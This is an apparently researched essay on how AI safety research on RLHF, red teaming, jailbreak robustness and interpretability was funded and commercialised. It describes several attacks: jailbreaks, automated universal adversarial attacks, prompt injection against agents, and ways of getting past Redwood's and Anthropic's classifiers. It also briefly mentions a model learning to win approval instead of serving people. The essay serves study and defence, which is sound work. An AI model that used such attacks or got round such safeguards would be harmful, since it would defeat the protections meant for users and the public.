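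The argument assumes that capability researchers had looked at RLHF and judged it correctly, but DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had misjudged it. Ngo quotes him on Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained with RLHF in 2022. Hassabis had expected the method to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy", but later concluded that a real chatbot needed it. He was comparing RLHF with an untrained "raw" network, so his conclusion doesn't settle whether imitation would have been enough. Still, his initial doubt shows that a well-funded laboratory could overlook a useful technique because of a wrong technical guess.

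Christiano named John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, as someone who would have done the work without him. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Habryka did not accept him as an independent case, because Schulman had safety motives too. Habryka guessed that Schulman would have stayed away from RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it was a commercial bottleneck. Habryka wanted to see an RLHF team at a laboratory with no ties to Christiano's circle, which ruled out Anthropic because its founders came from OpenAI.

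Sparrow does not meet that standard either. Ngo credits it to Geoffrey Irving, who had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI's RLHF team. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a web-browsing model that several safety-minded researchers had helped build. Ngo concludes that safety researchers expected other people to do the work anyway, but that those people were mostly other safety researchers who expected the same of them.

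Suppose three connected teams would each finish RLHF within six months of the others. If any one of them drops out, RLHF is delayed by at most six months, so each team can truthfully say that it made little difference. If all three drop out, RLHF is delayed until an unconnected team develops it, which might take years. Christiano's estimate of a few days is about one person's work, whereas Habryka and Ngo are mainly concerned with the effect of a whole community. Both estimates can be roughly right, but a donor who supports much of the community should care more about the community's effect.

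Unconnected teams had made at least some of the same progress. In 2021, Google researchers published FLAN, a language model they had trained on many tasks phrased as instructions, without collecting human preferences. One researcher who doubted that RLHF had much commercial effect called this kind of training an obvious step for any company. Without safety researchers, someone would probably still have built useful chatbots, but it is much less clear how soon a large company would have trusted one enough to release it to the public.

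### Inevitable or harmful

One critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either had no effect, because companies would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner or in a different way. By the critic's logic, he said, scaling up language models had no effect either, since someone would eventually have done it. He added that if RLHF did speed up AI, one would still have to weigh that harm against the benefits.

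But an earlier date can help product teams as much as safety researchers, so timing alone does not rescue the work. Let *S* be the date when safety researchers had a working method, *C* the date when companies would have had one without them, and *M* the date when language models became good enough for the method to matter commercially. Safety research gains a head start of *C* − *S*. Commercial progress gains only

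max(*C*, *M*) − max(*S*, *M*),

because the method cannot increase sales before *M*. If *S* is 2020 and both *C* and *M* are 2022, safety researchers gain two years and commerce gains nothing. If *C* is 2023, they gain three years and commerce gains one.

Christiano said that his team had developed RLHF before it was a big deal commercially and that others would have developed it once it mattered. Habryka did not find any team that had developed RLHF independently by the time of ChatGPT, which suggests that others would have taken longer than Christiano claimed.

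The case for developing RLHF early also depends on whether the head start was useful. Christiano thought the best argument against his work was that most of the follow-up research did not go well with GPT-3 and seemed to need stronger models. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, to become interesting with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could have let others develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. Ngo goes further and writes that, to a first approximation, the next step beyond RLHF never came.

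Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on ways to supervise advanced AI, defended working on RLHF before debate in a comment on Ngo's essay. Without RLHF as a baseline, he argued, a researcher who got good results from debate could not tell whether the debate had helped or the human labels alone explained the results. Marks has an obvious stake in the dispute, but his point about experiments is sound. He did not defend the overhang argument, which he thought looked half-baked in retrospect. Ngo complained that people had used that argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back.

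Ngo does not claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad for the world. He objects mainly that claims about what would otherwise have happened are so hard to check that people can use them to justify work they already wanted to do. When a commenter told him that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of mainstream alignment research, had praised the follow-up paper on summarisation, Ngo said this might move him towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

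### Leaving the method to product teams

In another online discussion, one participant suggested that companies would train their products on human feedback by default, so safety researchers should leave that to them and study the problems it would not solve. A model could learn, for instance, to win people's approval instead of doing what they wanted. The participant was unsure and had not thought about it much. Someone else generally agreed but made an exception for unusual versions of the method. Redwood Research, a non-profit, had tried to make a reward model's error rate extremely low, which a company might never attempt.

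This advice was easier to follow in 2022 than in 2017, when no product team was waiting to take over RLHF. By 2023, Christiano's own priorities were close to what it recommended. He wrote that better RLHF does not automatically count as progress on alignment. He favoured research on tasks where people cannot judge the answers, on rare but serious failures, and on small, deliberately created examples of deceptive behaviour.

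*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* surveys the method's weaknesses. It reports that relatively little public work had set them out systematically, despite RLHF's popularity. It also calls for companies to be open with auditors and others about how they use RLHF, since outsiders studying its failures depend on what companies disclose.

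## Red teaming: from safety exercise to a service companies buy

Red teaming came to language models from outside AI safety. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces it to US military simulations in the 1960s that were used to anticipate Soviet threats. By the early 1970s the US Air Force was sending specialists to break into its own computers, and companies later bought the same service, called penetration testing. Corporate buyers therefore already knew why they might pay outsiders to attack a product before customers used it.

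Chatbot developers had a commercial reason to red-team their products by 2016, when Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers, and Microsoft took it down. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Facebook's researchers then worked on the problem for several years, including on two projects that didn't need funding from safety donors. In 2019 they had people look for offensive messages that a filter would miss, retrained the filter on what they found, and repeated the process. In 2021 a Facebook team released about 5,000 conversations in which people had tried to make chatbots say offensive things.

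### The project that safety donors paid for

Redwood Research ran the early red-teaming project with the clearest philanthropic backing. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to it in 2021, totalling $9.42 million, then another $10.7 million in August 2022 and $5.3 million after that. All $25.4 million was general support that also paid for Redwood's other research, and the share that went to red teaming is unknown.

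*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to build a system that would never make one particular kind of mistake. Paul Christiano proposed the project, and Daniel Ziegler, first author of the 2019 paper on RLHF for language models, led the write-up. The team used injury to a fictional character as a stand-in for a catastrophe, since ordinary readers could recognise it. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation that introduced such an injury.

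The team trained a first classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages, mostly from fan fiction, and attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier wrongly accepted. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used software that helped them rewrite passages until they got past the classifier. The team retrained the classifier on the new failures after each round. The average time contractors needed to find a failure with the software rose from 13 minutes against the first classifier to 26 against the final one. Without the software, it rose from 20 minutes to 44.

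On 100,033 fresh passages of ordinary text, however, the first and last classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 that contained injuries. Both did well because the team had set a very strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages. This did almost no harm in story-writing, since the generator could try again and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. A customer-service chatbot that rejected a quarter of its acceptable answers would probably be slower and more expensive to run.

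In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), a retrospective posted as dmz, Ziegler wrote that the project "fell well short" of its target and that he regretted the positive tone of Redwood's first announcement. After publication, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting software and produced a graphic death scene that the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. Contractors had mostly submitted borderline cases because Redwood had told them to minimise the classifier's score, not to make the injuries as flagrant as possible. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the attackers' habits. He also thought the task was a poor model of the danger he cared about, because a small classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence, whereas the catastrophes that worried Redwood would require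 a highly capable system.

Redwood was trying to eliminate failures altogether, whereas a company might have been happy with a filter that took twice as long to defeat and did not make the product worse.

AI safety funding also reached university security researchers. Open Philanthropy recommended $330,000 over three years for Dawn Song's work at Berkeley on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to cope with inputs designed to fool it, and the same amount for her colleague David Wagner. Both already had long careers in computer security. The grants supported an existing academic field because it might help with AI safety.

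### Two company laboratories scale up the search

DeepMind replaced the human attackers with a model. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. Gopher wrote half a million conversational questions for the chatbot to answer, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%.

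The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the questioner for provoking offensive replies. The rate of offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the same word. The questioner kept exploiting one weakness, so the higher rate is poor evidence of how many different faults the chatbot had. The wider search also found faults unrelated to offence. In 1,709 cases the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data, and when asked for contact details it sometimes gave out real people's phone numbers.

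DeepMind employed most of the team. Ethan Perez, who led the research, also had fellowship support from the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy. Later that year he co-authored a larger study at Anthropic that used human attackers. The shift from donor funding to company labs is easier to see in his career than in either paper's budget. Anthropic's funding was similarly mixed. It was a company with investors, but Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and long-standing donor to AI safety, had led its first funding round in 2021.

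For Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 American crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say something harmful. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the worse one. About 46% of the attempts targeted one of the models, and the researchers used the workers' choices from those attempts to train a reward model that scored replies for harmlessness.

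The workers faced models of three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, in four versions:

| Version | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Plain | One sample conversation showed the model how to act as an assistant |
| Prompted | Fourteen sample conversations showed it being helpful, honest and harmless |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 replies and the reward model picked the least harmful |
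| RLHF | Reinforcement learning trained the prompted model to score well with the reward model |

By the reward model's scores, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other versions showed no such trend. The workers' own ratings of their success had no clear relationship with size. The reward model's scores are weaker evidence here, because Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to do well on them. Rejection sampling was the hardest version to attack, apparently because it tended to give evasive answers. Prompting a model with fourteen good examples made little difference, although this had looked effective in Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed questions. That discrepancy is a practical argument for paying live attackers.

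Even people found it difficult to judge how well an attack had worked. Four raters reached an agreement score of only 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. The score rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

The labour was cheap, with nearly all the workers earning between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. If that rate had applied to every attempt, payments for the whole dataset would have cost about $58,000 to $74,000 before salaries and computing, which a company could afford without a donor.

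### Finding, labelling and fixing failures

In red teaming, people or a model write test inputs for a system, and a person or a classifier labels the system's responses. The team then groups the failures to look for a common cause, repairs the system and tests it again.

How developers fix a failure found by red teaming depends on its cause. Perez and colleagues traced one offensive joke to the training data, where it occurred 546 times, and suggested removing such text before training future models. They also suggested blocking certain phrases or giving the chatbot examples of how to reject an offensive premise. Anthropic used its labelled replies to train safer models. Redwood retrained its classifier, but Ziegler concluded that his team should have done so much more often, because contractors kept reusing tactics that had worked.

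Attackers also respond to how they are paid. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers repeatedly filled in the same template, which was a quick way to earn more, and about 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attempts. The number of attacks can therefore overstate how thoroughly a model has been tested.

A clean result proves less than it seems to, even with an honest and varied sample. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that *n* random requests all go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

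*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

so 10,000 tests without a failure rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only failure rates above about 0.03%. A service that handles a million requests a day could still fail 300 times a day. Attackers are worse than this, because they choose their requests to cause failures. Perez and colleagues noted that an attacker needs only one success, while the defender must cover everything.

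They also listed advantages that a developer's own red team has over outsiders. It can run as many tests as its computers allow, look inside the model, check replies against private training data and fix faults before release. These are complementary assets in Teece's sense.

The benefits of testing also go largely to the company that pays, because a list of faults in its chatbot is most valuable to that company. Its share of the benefit, *a*, is therefore high, but it is lower for general knowledge about how models fail. Ganguli and colleagues released their data so that others could learn from it, but they warned that most organisations have strong reasons to keep such findings private, partly because they can be embarrassing. The static funding rule therefore predicts plenty of private testing and too little sharing.

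### Why outside buyers appeared

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 created a second kind of customer for red teaming. Thousands of companies began building products on models they had not trained, adding their own instructions, documents and connections to other software. A developer's red team could test the underlying model but not every product built on it.

Those customers bore the consequences when something went wrong. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The sum was only a few hundred dollars, but the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told people.

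Large companies also expect software suppliers to pass a security review, and AI products now face the same scrutiny. One testing product described by the security company CrowdStrike (2026) runs more than 100 known kinds of attack, ranks the faults by severity and matches them to public checklists, including one from the US standards agency NIST. The customer gets a report to help decide whether to launch. The report has some value even if the tests find nothing serious, because the customer can show it to a client or a regulator.

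AI agents, which carry out tasks and often have access to a company's files and software, increased the risks further. *Biztonsági startupot vásárolt magának az OpenAI* (2026), an article on the Hungarian trade site HWSW, points out that manipulating a system that acts on a user's behalf can do much more damage than a chatbot error. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. HWSW also cites a late 2025 warning from the research firm Gartner that web browsers with built-in agents were still too risky for most organisations.

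### What buyers paid

Security vendors started buying AI testing firms in 2024. Cisco announced a deal for Robust Intelligence that August, followed by Palo Alto Networks for Protect AI in April 2025 and Check Point for Lakera in September 2025. Irregular, which tests advanced models for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, announced $80 million in funding the same month as the Lakera deal.

OpenAI became a buyer itself in March 2026, when it announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, a start-up that makes software for testing AI applications. Promptfoo was less than two years old and had raised $23 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI's Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* (2026). Neither side disclosed the price. The best available guide is the valuation of about $85.5 million from Promptfoo's July 2025 funding round, reported in RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity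 Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026). OpenAI said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools, though some of those companies may not have paid for them.

Promptfoo gave its basic software away, so many users could have paid nothing. The analyst site Sacra describes a free version that includes red teaming up to a usage limit, alongside a paid product for large companies. Promptfoo has kept the software open source under OpenAI's ownership, so anyone can still copy it. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its commercial platform for running agents.

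On 3 November 2026 CrowdStrike announced two more purchases. Dreadnode, founded in 2023, attacks AI models and agents to find weaknesses before launch. Fiddler AI, founded in 2018, mainly monitors and explains what agents do. CrowdStrike did not disclose the prices, but press reports put them at about $95 million and $400 million, figures that The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026) attributes to the Wall Street Journal. CrowdStrike expected to complete the deals by the end of January 2027. Six days after CrowdStrike's announcement, Vanta, which helps companies show that they meet security standards, announced an agreement to buy Pillar Security, whose software tests and protects agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026).

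Promptfoo raised $23 million from investors, slightly less than the $25.4 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended for Redwood. Dreadnode's reported price is almost four times the Redwood total, but it is a less direct comparison because a purchase price reflects expected sales as well as research already done. The sector was still small within the security industry. SecurityWeek counted 426 security acquisitions in 2025, 13 of them involving AI companies, up from eight the year before.

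### Absorbed safety work or a separate industry

Few of these firms grew out of safety research. Yaron Singer, a Harvard computer scientist, co-founded Robust Intelligence after studying how machine-learning systems break. Promptfoo's founders had worked in engineering at the chat platform Discord and the identity-checking company Smile Identity. Dreadnode co-founder Will Pearce had led AI red teams at Microsoft and Nvidia. Irregular is closer to the safety community, since its co-founder Dan Lahav had co-written a RAND report on protecting advanced models from theft.

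Security firms have also begun selling to AI developers. Bugcrowd bought Mayhem Security (Bugcrowd, 2025), which tests ordinary software and also sells training environments to companies that build language models. Mayhem's founders hold doctorates from Carnegie Mellon University, and its automated system won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

Safety researchers had much more influence inside the AI laboratories. Anthropic, whose founders included safety researchers from OpenAI, treated red teaming as part of training a model. Even there, the methods came from several sources. Ganguli and colleagues adapted Facebook's approach and interviewed people from trust and safety, the departments that moderate content on online platforms, about how to protect workers from disturbing material.

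AI companies took over some work that safety researchers had begun, while a separate security industry expanded to cover AI products. That industry would probably have expanded without safety donors, because it already had attack methods, sales channels and customers used to paying for tests. Through the people they trained and supported, donors may have had more influence on how AI developers test their own models.

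The two traditions also target different failures. CrowdStrike's customers can test a product against a list of known attacks and fix what they find, which is worth paying for. Redwood wanted a system that would withstand attacks nobody had tried, and Ziegler distrusted the results partly because its classifier seemed to be improving against familiar tactics.

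## Jailbreak robustness: from academic problem to product defence

Before Redwood found that a defence can work against familiar attacks and fail against new ones, researchers had struggled with the same problem for almost a decade in image classifiers, networks that label what a picture shows. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel a picture. Such pictures became known as adversarial examples. In an example from the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a network correctly labels a picture of a panda, then labels an almost identical picture a wombat.

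The discovery was puzzling because the same networks did well on ordinary test pictures. One explanation in the 2013 paper was that adversarial examples are so rare that a test set almost never contains one, even though nearly every picture in the set has one very close to it. A developer could therefore get excellent test results with a network that was easy to attack. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) recounts that the altered pictures also fooled networks with different designs or training data. This meant attackers might not need access to the network they wanted to fool.

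Companies paid for some of this research from early on. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), all at Google, found that training a network on adversarial examples reduced its mistakes on ordinary images of handwritten digits. This gave companies a reason to care about the subject even if nobody was attacking their products. The field grew quickly. A reading list by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2018) linked to more than 1,000 papers by November 2019. His full list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

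The US military paid for robustness research too. DARPA (2019) announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme because existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance. Its example was a self-driving car system that read an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one team in a four-year project worth several million dollars. The Debrief describes a military risk, that an enemy could trick a targeting system into treating the enemy's vehicles as friendly.

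Robustness is a poor example of a field that safety donors created. It already had corporate, academic and military support, and Open Philanthropy's two grants of $330,000 to Berkeley security researchers added a little to that.

Safety researchers changed what the field was trying to prevent. Much of the academic work measured how often small changes to a picture caused any mistake. Redwood instead tried to eliminate a single kind of failure. Other safety researchers concentrated on worst-case misuse, such as a determined person trying to get a model's help with a biological weapon. That person can phrase the request in any way, and one success would matter more than most of the field's thousands of mislabelled pictures.

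The two lines of research met in 2023, when language models had become widely used products. Carlini and ten co-authors examined whether models trained to refuse harmful requests would still refuse when someone designed the worst possible input. In the same year, Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which showed that software could find attacks automatically and that these often worked on other companies' models. Zou and Wang were affiliated with the Center for AI Safety, a donor-funded non-profit, while Kolter and Fredrikson were professors at Carnegie Mellon University. The research made jailbreaks a more serious commercial problem, because a company could no longer assume that each one would take a person many hours to find, or that keeping its own model secret would protect it.

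### Three kinds of defence

The oldest defence is refusal training. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or use RLHF to reward it for refusing. This adds almost nothing to the cost of each reply. But the model still contains the harmful knowledge, and it has learned to refuse from a limited set of examples, so an unusual request may get through. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that refusal training alone stopped only 14% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts.

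Circuit breakers change a model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), whose first author was also Andy Zou, describes the training, which targets the representations that accompany harmful output. The training compares the old and new representations by their cosine, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. On harmful text, it pushes the cosine towards 0 to keep the model from continuing coherently. A second part of the training keeps representations unchanged on ordinary text and on examples of refusals. When the researchers left out the refusals, the model became more robust but less capable.

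The circuit breakers team claimed high robustness even against attackers with direct access to the model. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, broke the defence every time in that setting and concluded that the claim might overstate its robustness. He acknowledged that his result might not apply to ordinary chatbot users, who don't have such access. He also complained that overly optimistic tests of new defences had slowed the field since its early work on images.

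The third defence puts separate classifiers around the model instead of changing the model itself. One checks what the user sends, another checks what the model writes, and either can stop the exchange. When a new attack appears, a developer can retrain these classifiers without retraining the main model, but has to pay to run them on every request.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its version to stop universal jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this term for a single strategy that extracts detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. They reasoned that a person without scientific training who wanted to make a weapon would need correct, specific help at many steps and could not tell when the model was wrong. An attack that works on only one question is much less useful to that person. This goal was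 easier than Redwood's because the system could let some harmful text through and still succeed.

The developers start with a constitution, as in Constitutional AI, but this one lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model writes requests and answers of each kind. Software then translates and paraphrases them, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers train both classifiers on the results and on harmless requests from contractors, which help prevent unnecessary refusals. The output classifier updates its score with each token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces, and cuts off the reply if the score passes a threshold. This lets users read an answer as it appears, without waiting for a final check.

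Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report faults. It offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. None of the 183 active participants succeeded. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

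That prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so the human testing was not done on a product Anthropic could have sold. The more practical version reduced the success rate of the machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

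In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a model guarded by classifiers. The 339 people who passed at least one of the eight levels spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them cleared every level, all in the last two days, and one of the four found a universal jailbreak. The test was harder on the defence than real use would be, because an automatic grader gave attackers feedback and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000, or about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours, so paying only for success can be a very cheap way to get outside testing.

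Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate checks with a classifier that reads each reply together with the request that prompted it. This made disguised answers easier to recognise but increased the compute the classifiers needed by half. To reduce it, they added a first check that uses very little compute, a linear probe that calculates a weighted sum of numbers the main model has already produced while writing its reply. Only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores to decide whether to stop the reply.

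| | First practical version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | Fell from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests | One serious weakness found in about 198,000 human attempts |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% of requests |
| Added computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Human testing | More than 3,000 hours on the earlier prototype, then about 3,700 in the public demo | About 1,700 hours |

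An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The testers found no attack on the successor that got answers this detailed to all eight.

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* makes the comparison between generations look clearer than it is. It reports an 87% drop in refusals from the original 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran a system with the older design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so most of the improvement did not come from the new design. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design in 695,000 attempts, and one in the new system in 198,000. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to reveal 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The new system is probably harder to break, but one success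 is too few to show by how much. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

### The cost of guarding a million requests

The fall in computing cost is much larger and easier to establish. If a company spends one cent on computing for each request, or $10,000 per million requests, the 2025 classifiers would add $2,370 per million and their successor about $100. For a service that handles a million requests a day, the annual cost of the classifiers would fall from about $865,000 to $36,500.

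Wrongly refused requests also cost money. The earlier system would refuse 3,800 more requests per million, and its successor 500 more. If each unnecessary refusal loses the company 50 cents in business, refusals would cost $1,900 with the first system and $250 with the second. The total cost would fall from $4,270 to $350, and refusals would account for most of the $350.

Under the static rule, such a fall in cost can change a company's decision. Suppose the classifiers prevent an average of $10,000 in harm to the world per million requests, and the company captures 5% of that benefit, or $500. It would turn down the first system at $4,270 but buy the second at $350, even though its share of the benefit is still 5%. A donor who wants companies to protect the public could therefore fund research that makes protection cheaper.

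The prices and the value of the harm are invented, and the percentages depend on the model. Anthropic calculated the 1% figure for Claude Opus 4, one of its larger models. The same second-stage classifier would add proportionally more to the cost of running a small, cheap model.

### Customers as victims and customers as attackers

If planted text hijacks a bank's AI agent and makes it reveal account details, the bank suffers the damage. The bank will pay to prevent this, and will probably choose a supplier partly on how well the supplier prevents it. Weapons misuse is different because the user wants the harmful answer and the possible victims have no connection to the company. Few customers would pay extra to protect them, and a biologist with a legitimate question may prefer a model with fewer safeguards.

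Most of the recent investment has gone into protecting customers. Kolter and Fredrikson founded Gray Swan in 2023, the year they published their paper on automated attacks. Gray Swan (2026) announced $40 million in new funding and said it had more than 20 customers, including AI developers and other large companies. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* puts the company's valuation at $200 million. Gray Swan runs a public contest site, the Arena, and uses the attacks people submit there to train two products. One automatically attacks a customer's AI system, and the other filters that system's inputs and outputs.

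The investors gave commercial reasons for investing. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* describes corporate security chiefs who want to approve AI agents but need protection first. Wing Venture Capital's *Investing in Gray Swan* presents Gray Swan's testing for AI developers as a way to win business from banks and healthcare companies. HiddenLayer, a similar firm, raised $100 million in September 2026, partly to protect AI coding agents (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). Together the two firms raised $140 million in 2026, more than five times Redwood's grants from Open Philanthropy, though mostly to meet a different need from the one those grants served.

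Prizes for attacking AI models have also grown. Gray Swan's *Latest News* advertised $40,000 for a jailbreaking championship in August 2024. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a $300,000 contest that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI sponsored in October 2026. It focused on prompt injection against agents, the kind of attack that worries corporate buyers. Fredrikson told Kahn that skilled contestants in 2024 could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day, and that AI companies had since made their models substantially more robust. His firm sells both attacks and defences, which makes him well informed but also gives him a commercial interest in the subject.

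OpenAI's bug bounties separate the two kinds of protection. Its public safety programme accepts reports of hijacked agents and exposed user data, but Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) notes that jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI handles biological risks through restricted programmes that researchers must apply to join. In July 2026 it doubled the top reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000 and made that programme permanent, as NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* reports. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which may keep dangerous findings from spreading but also makes it harder for outsiders to learn how well the safeguards work.

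OpenAI's top payment for conventional security flaws rose to $172,000 in November 2026, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). That maximum, which includes bonuses for exceptional findings, is more than three times the biology reward. The gap doesn't directly measure how much OpenAI values each kind of protection, because the price of a bug also depends on how hard it is to find and who else would buy it.

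Companies still spend money on preventing weapons misuse. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, identify reputation, regulation and usefulness as the main commercial incentives for safety research. A model linked to an attack would badly damage its developer's reputation, and regulators may demand evidence of robustness before they allow AI in dangerous settings. Delaney and colleagues classed 10 of 80 safety papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as robustness research. They suspected that the companies did more robustness research than they published, because details of a defence could help attackers.

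The companies' own policies provide another incentive. Anthropic's policy allowed it to release a model with dangerous chemical or biological capabilities only if it could reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and it developed its classifiers partly to meet that condition. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including these classifiers, because it could not rule out that the model had such capabilities. That July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology, also as a precaution. Its safeguards used a fast filter to find conversations about biology and a more compute-intensive check on those it flagged. In February 2026 OpenAI took the same precaution for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, and gave vetted security professionals broader access than ordinary users.

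Such a policy can greatly change the private return on a safeguard. If a company will not sell a model without the classifiers, they are worth as much to it as the sales they make possible, even if no customer wants them. The incentive is only as strong as the policy, and the company can change its own policy.

Protection against weapons misuse also depends on what other developers do. A bank is safer if its own supplier has good defences, whatever the rest of the industry does, but someone who wants help with a weapon can look for the least protected model that is capable enough. Fredrikson recalled that in 2024 some openly released Chinese models could be jailbroken within minutes. Developers who release a model for download cannot make users run a separate classifier alongside it. One company's spending on misuse defences may therefore do little to protect the public while an equally capable,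 unguarded model is available elsewhere.

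## Interpretability: from a small research programme to venture-funded companies

The first check in Anthropic's 2026 jailbreak classifiers takes little compute and uses the model's internal activations, so it applies interpretability research in a product. For most of its history, the field had little like this to offer paying customers. Investors still funded it, and by February 2026 they had put more than $200 million into one interpretability start-up, Goodfire.

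### Olah's programme and its funders

Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, did more than anyone to start the research that safety researchers now usually call interpretability. At Google Brain, he and his colleagues made pictures of what individual neurons in an image classifier respond to. A neuron is a small unit that combines its inputs into a single number, called its activation. In 2018 Olah moved to OpenAI, where his team studied one image classifier almost neuron by neuron. In 2021 he co-founded Anthropic and turned to language models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore funded the core of the programme years before any of them had an obvious way to sell the results.

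Donors mostly paid for work around that core. Redwood Research, whose general grants also covered its red teaming, traced how a small version of GPT-2 works out which of two named people should end a sentence. In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and several co-authors applied a method called sparse autoencoders to language models, at about the same time as Anthropic. They did part of this work through MATS, a training programme for safety researchers that relies heavily on grants. Cunningham then joined Anthropic and later led its 2026 paper on jailbreak classifiers. The US National Science Foundation also funded interpretability, awarding $9 million in 2024 to a Northeastern University project that lets academics study the insides of large open models. It is hard to estimate what would have happened without donors, because they funded the training of some of the people whom companies then hired.

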